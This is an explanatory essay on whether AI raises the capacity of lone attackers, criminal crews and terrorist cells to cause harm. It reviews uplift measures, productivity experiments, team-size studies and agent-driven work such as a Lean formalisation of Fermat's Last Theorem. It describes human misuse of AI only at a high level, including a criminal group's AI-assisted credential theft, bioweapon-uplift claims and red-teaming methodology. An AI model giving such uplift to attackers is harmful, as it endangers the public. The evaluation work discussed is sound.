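# Does AI shift the balance of power toward harmful small groups?

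## What does it mean for AI to favour harmful small groups?

Researchers in security and AI governance disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) shifts the balance of power toward small groups that intend harm. A small actor is a lone person or a group of a few people without the money, staff or protection of a state or large organisation. Small actors have always been able to kill or steal on a small scale. Large-scale destruction has mostly required laboratories, specialists and years of work, which states could fund but small actors could not. AI systems that explain, plan, write code and carry out long tasks might now supply part of what small actors lacked.

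In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put new kinds of abuse within reach of individuals, because these technologies need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies this warning to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Anyone able to make a biological weapon probably holds a doctorate and has a career to lose, while people who want to kill strangers usually lack the discipline to learn how. An AI that could guide an angry amateur through every step would supply the missing ability.

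### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI helps less-skilled people and small teams most.
2. Harmful projects need the same skills as the lawful work in which economists have measured that help.
3. Malicious small groups can get the tools.
4. Defenders do not gain enough to offset what attackers gain.
5. So harm from small groups rises.

The first premise draws on economic studies of skill levelling, where the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers narrows when both use AI. Those studies covered ordinary jobs, so the second premise is needed to extend their results to crime and violence. On access to tools, Google reported that the underground market for illicit AI tools matured in 2025, making attacks easier for people with few resources. The fourth premise may hold in some fields but not others. Amodei expects attackers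 to keep the advantage in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment require organised effort by many people. He has some hope that defence will keep up in computer security.

The word "most" makes the first premise stronger than the conclusion requires. Harm from small groups rises if AI helps enough of them succeed where they would have failed, even if experts gain more. Beginners could also gain the most but still fail at the decisive step, which would leave harm unchanged. We therefore can't tell whether harm will rise just from a study of who benefits most.

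The list also leaves out the premise that enough people must want to do the harm and persist with it. Amodei thinks the best objection targets this premise. Most lone attackers are disturbed people who may not have the patience for a project lasting months, and a disease that could infect its maker would fit few violent fantasies. He answers that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and that the wish to kill as many people as possible has to arise only once. That answer supports the claim that a single catastrophe could happen, but gives less support to the claim that harm rises generally, which depends on many willing people. Many people are willing to commit fraud and extortion, though, because these crimes are profitable.

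### The people in question

Four kinds of small actor recur in the literature, and they lack different things.

Lone attackers usually lack skill, though some have been highly skilled. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. In a more recent case, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. According to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), police allege that the suspect used AI in the possible planning. Even if the suspect did use AI, it may not have made the plan any more dangerous.

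Criminal groups tend to have enough skill but too few people. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes a group known as TeamPCP that planned, built and ran a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. It used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out many steps on their own.

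Terrorist cells may have patience and commitment but lack technical training. Writers often use examples that are larger than a cell. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and a large following. So does Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgency. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and daily operations. Evidence about such organisations applies only partly to a group of five people.

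Trained insiders already have both skill and access. Amodei's example is Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who appears to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Such a person gains very little from an AI that only brings beginners up to a professional standard, but could gain more from one that extends what professionals can do. Amodei expects some experts to become capable of larger attacks too.

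### Three comparisons

Writers who say that AI "favours" small groups use three comparisons, and often switch between them without saying so. They may compare small actors that have AI with the same actors without it, small actors with large ones when both have AI, or attackers with defenders.

Suppose a criminal crew can search 2 computer networks a week for weaknesses and a state agency can search 100. After both adopt AI, the crew can search 8 and the agency, which can afford to run far more AI agents at once, can search 600. The crew searches four times as many networks as before, but it has fallen further behind the agency. The gap between them has grown from 98 networks a week to 592, and the agency now searches 75 times as many as the crew, up from 50.

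Neither result determines what happens to victims. The owners of the six extra networks are worse off however well the agency is doing. But if network owners also use AI, and close three quarters of the weaknesses the crew would have found, the crew's 8 searches yield no more than its 2 searches used to. The harm a small group causes depends on how much more it can do than before, minus what defenders prevent, while its strength relative to the state affects who holds power over whom.

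Two official forecasts from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) follow much the same pattern as the invented case, and someone could quote either one selectively to support either side. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the agency rated how much different attackers would gain. For phishing and similar deception, it gave low-skilled hackers its highest rating, though "from low base", and gave highly capable states a lower one. It expected low-skilled hackers to gain nothing in moving through a network after breaking in, and judged highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), it again expected novices to gain from a low base, largely through tools that skilled criminals would sell them, but expected only the most capable states to get AI's full potential in the near term.

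The phrase "nation-state-level reach" in the SecurityWeek headline blurs the same distinction. The article says that AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of larger groups, such as those tied to states, but it also lists groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea that are adopting AI. Criminals may be catching up with what state hackers could do a few years ago while those hackers improve too.

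The NCSC said in its 2024 annual review that AI would help cyber defence more than it would help any adversary. In its 2025 assessment, it expected that benefit to spread unevenly, with some systems keeping pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion becoming more vulnerable. Both judgements can be true. Even if AI helps the average defender more than it helps attackers, a small group can choose to attack the defenders who have fallen behind.

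### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. If a person's chance of success is *p*₀ without AI and *p*₁ with it, absolute uplift is the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, and relative uplift is the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the ratio as the main measure for dangerous tasks. The ratio has no units, so researchers can use it to compare a gain in speed with a gain in accuracy.

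The ratio can also mislead badly when people start from very different places, as in this made-up example:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 |
| Trained specialist | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 |

Over 100 attempts each, AI raises the beginners' successes from 1 to 4 and the specialists' from 50 to 60. If every success does equal damage, AI adds more than three times as much harm through the specialists, even though their success rate rises by only 20% while the beginners' quadruples.

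The number of people in each group can reverse this. If beginners make 1,000 attempts for every 100 by specialists, beginners account for 30 extra successes and specialists for 10. If AI also leads more beginners to try, the total rises further. Expected harm is the product of four quantities: how many people attempt the thing, how often each tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. An experiment that measures only the chance of success leaves out the other three. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks on these quantities and found that no single quantity drove the increase in risk across all nine.

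When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio's denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. But the ratio is infinite whether the success rate rises from zero to 0.1% or from zero to 90%, so it doesn't show the size of the increase. Ratios are also unstable when the baseline success rate is very low. In a trial with 50 people in each group, 1 success without AI and 4 with it give a ratio of 4, but one more lucky success in the group without AI would cut the ratio to 2.

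High baselines create the opposite problem. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, planning trials around a fivefold gain as the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. But people who already succeed more than a fifth of the time cannot improve fivefold, because that would put their chance of success above 100%. Such a threshold can therefore flag help to beginners but not to specialists who already succeed that often. The baseline also matters for Amodei's statement that by mid-2025 AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Without an estimate of the original likelihood, we can infer little from it about how many attacks to expect.

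### Better than what?

Both measures depend on *p*₀, and much of the public argument about AI misuse is about how to set it. Suppose 1% of people could finish some task with no help, 10% with search engines, textbooks and online forums, and 12% with AI as well. The ratio is 12 if *p*₀ is the success rate with no help, and 1.2 if it is the rate with those other resources. The second figure describes what AI contributed, because a person refused by a chatbot still has a search engine.

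Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want the baseline group in any trial to have web search, documentation and other common tools. They add a condition in which the AI works alone, to test whether the human contributes anything or just passes on the AI's answer. They say that red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, rarely includes such a baseline and so cannot show how much the output would have helped anyone. Some developers include this baseline in their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and objects that the company never defines how much uplift is material.

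Sceptics in 2023 argued that everything a chatbot could say about biological weapons was already on Google. Amodei replies that this was never true, because genomes are freely available online but certain key steps and a good deal of practical know-how are not. Trials with a proper comparison group can test these claims.

The baseline also changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway, which tends to shrink the measured effect. It also finds that leading organisations define "uplift" in conflicting ways. For instance, the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, while OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next. A new model may add almost nothing to what last year's model already gave a criminal, even if the two together have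 added a great deal to what the criminal could do in 2022. A company deciding whether to release the new model cares about the gain over last year's model, but judging whether AI has changed the balance of power requires measuring the total gain since 2022.

### Who holds the view, and who doubts it

Anthropic said in 2026 that lone individuals can now create threats that were impossible a year earlier (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). This goes beyond Amodei's forecast. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that AI developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern.

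Scholars of terrorism are often more sceptical, partly because terrorists have tended to prefer cheap, reliable and simple tools to sophisticated ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight, and to strengthen counterterrorism as well. In computer security, Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. The largest estimated increase in risk from the AI of late 2025 was for phishing by amateurs, but in the other scenarios the attacker's skill did not clearly predict the increase. The team calls its numbers illustrative, and most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. Human experts also assessed one scenario, and they predicted much larger increases than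 the models did.

Amodei worries substantially more about the use of AI to seize or hold power, most likely by governments and other large actors, than about destruction by individuals or small groups.

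## Does AI raise the output of less-skilled workers more than that of experts?

In most of the early experiments, economists gave people an AI assistant and measured what they produced, and the weakest performers gained the most. Some later studies of business owners and programmers found the opposite, so the argument's first premise holds only under certain conditions.

### The customer-support study

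The best-known evidence for skill levelling comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. Their employer, a large software company, introduced an AI assistant in stages, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. During each conversation, the assistant suggested replies that the worker could send, edit or ignore. Because workers received the assistant at different times, the economists could compare the change in each worker's output with the change among colleagues who did not have it yet.

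Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, or about half a problem more per hour. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats per hour but resolved no more problems than before. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. Among the best workers, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was easier than thinking of a better reply.

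Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the supplier built the tool. It trained the assistant on past conversations labelled by outcome, and flagged those that came from top performers. The suggestions therefore passed on the habits of the best staff, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. Beginners gained more because top workers already used these methods. In the chats, low-skilled workers began to write more like their skilled colleagues, which fits this explanation. Some of the improvement also lasted without the tool, since people who had used it still worked faster during software outages than they had before its arrival.

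Managers chose who got the tool first, so access was not random, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results. The study's age is a bigger limitation, because the assistant ran on an early GPT model. The study also covered only one job at one company.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other early experiments in which less-skilled workers gained more. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of 444 professionals doing writing tasks, and the weaker writers improved most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants, and the less-skilled half improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the more-skilled half. In a study of 4,867 software developers, Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced.

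Percentages like these can overstate how much AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers. If a weak consultant scores 2 and a strong one 5, gains of 43% and 17% both add about 0.85 points, so the gap barely changes. The customer-support result doesn't have this problem, because the top workers resolved no more issues per hour than before.

### Does levelling extend beyond one occupation?

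People in the same job at the same employer are fairly similar in skill, because the employer has already turned away those who could not do the work. An amateur and a trained specialist differ much more than two help-desk workers do, so a study of a single workplace is weak evidence of whether AI would bring the amateur close to the specialist's level.

An early test on a broader population was discouraging for the levelling view. *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) tested 1,041 British adults on improving an email, assessing two opposing texts and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. ChatGPT raised scores on all three tasks. It mostly narrowed differences between people in the same occupational group, but not between occupational groups or levels of education, and older people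 fell further behind younger ones.

Cruces and colleagues point out that the British tasks had no education gap for AI to close, because more-educated people did no better than others without it. This weakens the result as evidence against the idea that AI narrows such gaps. Their own experiment used a task on which education did matter.

The participants were 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, recruited in late 2025. The less-educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course, and the more-educated group had completed more than half. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, along with a report containing text, a table and a chart, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Content counted for two thirds of the score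 and writing for one third. An AI model marked the answers, and two economics students who marked a tenth of them by hand gave similar scores.

Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, with the less-educated group that had worked without AI set at zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
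|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, no AI | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Main task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up, people who had no AI earlier | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up, people who had AI earlier | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

An AI assistant cut the gap between more-educated and less-educated people on the main task from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations, or by about three quarters. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.548 means that the average more-educated person scores higher than about 71% of the less-educated group. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Less-educated people with the assistant also did far better than more-educated people without it.

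In the follow-up, the gap between more- and less-educated people was 0.200 among those who had used AI and 0.300 among those who never had it, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and the less-educated among them kept a small gain of 0.171. For the most part, then, the levelling lasted only while people had the assistant.

The chat records help explain why. About 64% of those who used the assistant pasted its full text into their answer, and less-educated people were ten percentage points more likely to do so. Heavy users who spent little time on the task scored as well as heavy users who spent longer, but in the follow-up the quick group scored 0.065 and the slower group 0.732. These are associations, since people chose how much effort to make, but they suggest that someone can hand in good work with AI while understanding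 very little of it.

The study's design made it easier for the assistant to narrow the gap between less-skilled and more-skilled participants, because the task needed no specialist knowledge and the researchers had loaded the report into the assistant beforehand, so nobody had to find the relevant information. The comparison group also had to work without outside sources, whereas uplift is usually measured against people with ordinary internet access. This lower baseline probably matters little here, because the report contained everything needed for the answer.

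### Business owners in Kenya

Running a business is a much less defined task than answering one email. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. Half could question an adviser built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp as often as they liked. The other half got a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. The team tracked revenue and profit through four surveys over two months.

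On average the AI adviser made no detectable difference, but owners whose businesses started in the stronger half did better with it and those in the weaker half did worse. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports a loss of nearly 10% among the weaker businesses and a gain of possibly more than 15% among the stronger ones. The team planned this comparison before seeing the results, so they are unlikely to have found the pattern by searching through the data.

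Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. Weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can easily reduce profit. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their circumstances, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts. This explanation rests on an exploratory reading of chats and survey answers, so it is less certain than the performance figures.

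The "weak" owners were educated. The typical participant had a college degree and about a year in business. The Kenyan experiment grouped people by how well they were already doing the task, whereas the Argentine one grouped them by schooling. An intelligent, educated person can still be a novice, with too little experience in a field to judge advice about it.

### Programmers

Software is the most studied field, and the results conflict. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and ran it on millions of contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They compared each programmer's output in periods of heavier and lighter AI use. AI wrote about 41% of the code from new American users and 28% of the code from the most experienced. In the paper's first version, the team expected this difference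 in use to narrow the gap between juniors and seniors, other things being equal.

The final version, published in *Science* in 2026, reported the opposite. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the institute where several of the team work, AI raised output by an estimated 3.6% overall. Senior developers got the benefit and also moved more readily into new areas of programming. Early-career developers had no significant gain, so the people who used AI most appear to have benefited least. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and it measured output by counting contributions, which vary greatly in size and value. The experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which juniors gained more, are therefore still evidence against a general rule that AI favours senior programmers.

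Trials by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, address the narrower question of whether experts gain from AI at all. In the first, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid early-2025 AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

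A study of 16 people is too small to prove that AI is little use to experts, though many people took that slowdown as proof. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. The estimates ranged from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to tasks taking 193% more.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who returned from the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with a range of uncertainty from 38% less to 9% more. For the newcomers, the estimate was 4% less, ranging from 15% less to 9% more. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call these estimates unreliable and say they probably understate the time saved, because the trial missed the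 people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Many developers stayed out because they would no longer work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

METR's later pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant eight hours of working time to make the same program for training AI models run faster. Some used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and others its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. The study compares two models, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of AI. But its result means the slowdown seen in early 2025 is a poor guide to what skilled people can gain from AI now.

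None of METR's trials compared experts with beginners. They can show that experts gain, but they can't show which group gains more.

### Why the results differ

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials in a university course, offers a way to sort the findings. Where AI levelled performance, either the tool supplied know-how that weaker users lacked, or people used it for work it did reliably well. Where AI widened the gap or did harm, users had to decide for themselves what to accept. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found both patterns among consultants. AI narrowed the performance gap between them on tasks within the model's ability, but on a task beyond it, consultants with AI reached the right answer less often than those without.

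The same tool can produce both patterns, as a made-up example shows. Acting on a good suggestion earns a business $20, and acting on a bad one costs it $10. An owner who picks a good suggestion with probability *q* gains 20*q* − 10(1 − *q*) dollars on average, which is positive only if *q* is more than one third. An owner who chooses well 20% of the time therefore loses $4 on average, while one who chooses well 60% of the time gains $8. If the tool improves until 95% of its suggestions are good, even an owner who picks at random gains $18.50 on average, so judgement is worth much less.

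This is why the boundary between the two patterns can move. Otis and colleagues argue in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that open-ended problems make human judgement more important, whereas people can often use AI's output on narrow tasks almost unchanged. But they tested a model from 2023. If a shop owner gave a better model the accounts, it might predict that a price cut would ruin the shop. It would still lack any facts the owner left out, and weaker owners may not know which ones matter.

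Skill with AI is easier to acquire than expertise in a field. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats this skill as a form of human capital, and reports that light training reduced the spread in performance without lowering the average. In Argentina, more-educated people wrote more specific first requests and organised their conversations better, which may explain part of the gap that remained. A determined beginner could learn these habits in days, but learning a field well enough to catch the model's mistakes takes far longer.

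Some of the levelling occurs only because the test is too easy. If an expert scores 9 out of 10 without AI and a beginner scores 5, a tool that answers everything correctly takes both to 10, and there are no harder questions on which the expert could pull ahead. Cruces and colleagues checked for this and found that, with AI, about 13% of the less-educated group and 21% of the more-educated group scored in the top band, so most people still had room to improve. The maximum score therefore can't explain most of the narrowing, although it may hide some of the more-educated group's gains. A study meant to warn about dangerous skills would need tasks hard enough to show whether AI lets specialists do things they couldn't do before.

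An AI tool's own skill can limit how much it helps experts. The help-desk tool could teach top workers little because it had learned from them, but a model that outperforms the best people in a field can help everyone in it. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality between workers can rise at some stages of AI progress and fall at others, so a result from one generation of AI may not hold for the next.

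AI agents could narrow or widen the gap between less-skilled workers and experts. An agent that finishes a whole job leaves less for the user to get wrong, but it also produces more work to check and may let an expert run several jobs at once. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written code changes that software projects had accepted. Core developers, who know a project well, got more of their agents' work merged into it and reviewed that work in more depth. Peripheral developers tended to merge changes before verification was complete. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) likewise found that experienced programmers enjoyed working with agents but preferred to stay in charge.

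Understanding seems to suffer more with agents than it did with the Argentine chat assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had people write a program with or without a coding agent and then extend it unaided. The agent helped people write the program, but its users understood their code less well and were no better prepared to extend it. Those who pasted in requests and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. This is a serious weakness if the agent stops partway through a job, but it matters little otherwise.

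### What would have to hold for harmful projects

AI would narrow the gap between novices and experts in crime or violence only if it were as reliable at the harmful task as the assistants in these experiments were at emails and support chats, and did not refuse to help. The employer or the researchers had set up every one of those assistants to help with the work. An individual or small group is unlikely to have an assistant trained on thousands of labelled examples of successful attacks, and must usually rely on a general model that may refuse.

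The user would also need some way to recognise bad output. This is fairly easy in fraud, because a beginner can see which deceptive messages get replies and drop the others without understanding why they failed. Writing persuasive messages is also close to the work in which economists found levelling, which fits the high rating that Britain's NCSC gave low-skilled hackers for phishing. Beginners get no such feedback on a project in which mistakes stay hidden for weeks. Anyone attempting one has to choose among plausible suggestions, as the Kenyan owners did, and the weaker owners chose badly.

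An attack would also require someone to define the problem, whereas the Argentine participants received a clear question and all the information they needed to answer it. They also earned marks for spelling, tone and a partly correct diagnosis, but an attack that is mostly right may still fail completely. And because most of the levelling disappeared once participants no longer had the assistant, a beginner would need access to AI throughout the project.

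AI may persuade more beginners to try a task even where it doesn't make them better at it. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research on business founders, cites a study by Cao and Bhatia in which AI encouraged people to start businesses, especially those with no managerial experience. Together with the Kenyan result, this suggests that AI can draw in the people least able to judge its advice. If AI did the same for crime, attempts would rise even if the average beginner's chance of success stayed flat or fell.

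## Does AI help small teams more than large organisations?

A group's size is separate from its members' skill. A team of five programmers may be more skilled, on average, than the thousands a bank employs. Evidence that AI helps weaker workers catch up with stronger ones therefore doesn't show whether it helps small groups catch up with large ones. To do that, AI would have to supply what additional colleagues would have contributed.

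### One person with AI against a pair

Dell'Acqua, who had also studied the consultants, and colleagues tested this directly at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024 (*The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2025). They analysed the work of 791 employees, who had spent more than ten years at the company on average. Each employee spent a day developing a proposal for a real problem in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Experts who did not know which group a proposal came from scored its quality from 1 to 10.

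The table shows average quality, in standard deviations above that of people who worked alone without AI, and the share of proposals that ranked in the top tenth of all submissions.

| | Average quality | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0.00 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well on average as a pair without it. The average benefit of having a partner fell from 0.24 standard deviations without AI to 0.02 with it. The size of that drop is a rough estimate, because the experiment produced only 550 proposals across its four groups.

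Pairs with AI produced top-tenth proposals about twice as often as individuals with AI, although this difference might be due to chance. A second person may matter more when a project needs an outstanding idea than when a decent one will do. But if two people work separately and each has a 7.7% chance of producing a top-tenth proposal, they have about a 15% chance of producing at least one, the same as a pair working together.

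They would still have to recognise the better proposal. Participants first wrote five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people who had AI, whether alone or in pairs. A random choice would succeed 20% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to agree with its users, whereas a human colleague raises objections.

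The experiment also shows why team size and skill should be considered separately. Employees who rarely worked on new products gained 0.32 standard deviations from using AI alone, and almost nothing from working in a pair without it. Regular product developers gained 0.43 from AI. AI therefore substituted for a colleague in both groups, but it didn't help the less experienced employees more.

The finding that one person with AI can match two people without it doesn't show that one person can match twenty. The pairs were mostly strangers who met by video for a single day, so they had little of the shared experience that makes established teams effective. Participants only wrote proposals and didn't have to manufacture or sell anything. People with AI received an extra hour of training in how to use it, though those who ignored the suggested prompts did just as well.

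### The costs of working in a group

People form teams partly because no one can know everything. The economist Benjamin Jones uses the term "burden of knowledge" to describe how, as a field grows, its members specialise more narrowly and depend more on one another. Without AI, P&G's R&D staff leaned toward technical proposals and its commercial staff toward marketing ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, even among people working alone. The assistant provided enough knowledge of the other field to do some of a specialist's work, and nobody had to explain one department's concerns to the other.

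The employees were experienced and were doing a neighbouring department's work, so they could judge the AI's suggestions far better than a group with no chemist could judge an AI's advice on chemistry.

Larger groups also have to spend more effort on coordination. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, so 4 people have 6 pairs and 40 people have 780. If AI lets 4 people do the work of 40, it removes nearly all the meetings and misunderstandings along with the salaries. P&G's managers had complained about these problems, including the difficulty of getting R&D and commercial staff into the same meeting.

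Whether AI saves more effort for small groups or large organisations depends on the project. Someone working alone has no colleagues to coordinate with, so they benefit when AI lets them attempt a project that would otherwise have required recruiting others. A large company already has the people and can use AI to help them coordinate.

### From writing code to releasing software

Small groups need to finish work, and their activity can rise much more than the amount they finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools: tools that completed code as people typed, agents that worked alongside the developer, and agents that could finish a task unsupervised.

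The economists measured activity in commits, which are saved sets of related changes. Commits rose by 40% with the first generation of tools, 140% with the first two generations and 180% with all three. Lines of code rose even more, to about 17 times their earlier level. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, or versions packaged for users, by 30%.

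The study by Demirer and colleagues is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because developers chose whether to adopt AI. The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Their figures look hard to reconcile with the 3.6% gain that Daniotti and colleagues found among programmers, but, as Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* notes, that estimate covers only the period up to the end of 2024, before the newer agents spread.

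Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release, and faster coding doesn't speed up any of that. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strongly this limits the gains. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both set to 1 before AI. With equal weights, finished output is

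*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as 1 − 1/0.25. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases without limit, output rises by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output.

Large organisations have an advantage wherever careful review matters, because they can hire more reviewers, while a lone developer's time is limited. But a developer who needs a program to work only once can skip much of the review that a company's customers would demand. Agents may also take over more of the reviewing. Counting releases may understate the gain from AI if each release now contains more than it used to.

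A team that finishes its software must also find users for it. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found more new apps from mid-2025. The increase was sharp in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but there was little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to reach a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar pattern in books, where Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

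An established company has a brand and customers, which AI doesn't give a newcomer. Lacking these would hold back a small software firm more than a criminal group, because victims don't choose to be attacked. However, we can't tell from these data whether small producers are gaining on large ones, because the data leave out most of the software that companies write for internal use.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

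Computer-checked mathematics is an example of how much one person can do when review is automatic. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check. Mathematicians expected formalising Wiles's proof to take years.

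In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising the theorem by a more modern route, confirms in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof is complete.

The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, contributed little mathematics. Anthropic describes his input as occasional instructions about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote only one line of Lean, which stated the goal. Peng did not need to read millions of lines, because the computer rejected any step that did not follow. This automatic check removes most of the reviewing that slowed the developers on GitHub. Few other projects can be checked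 so completely, so the Fermat result is close to the best case for one person directing many agents.

The result also depended on the work of many people besides the "one researcher". A small team at Anthropic, which had built the model, started the run. The agents relied on Mathlib, a library written by a community of mathematicians, and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of one another's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements still need proof and how they depend on one another. Peng and three others had built the platform, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. Peng was an expert in directing agents at this kind of task, and a newcomer could not have expected the same result.

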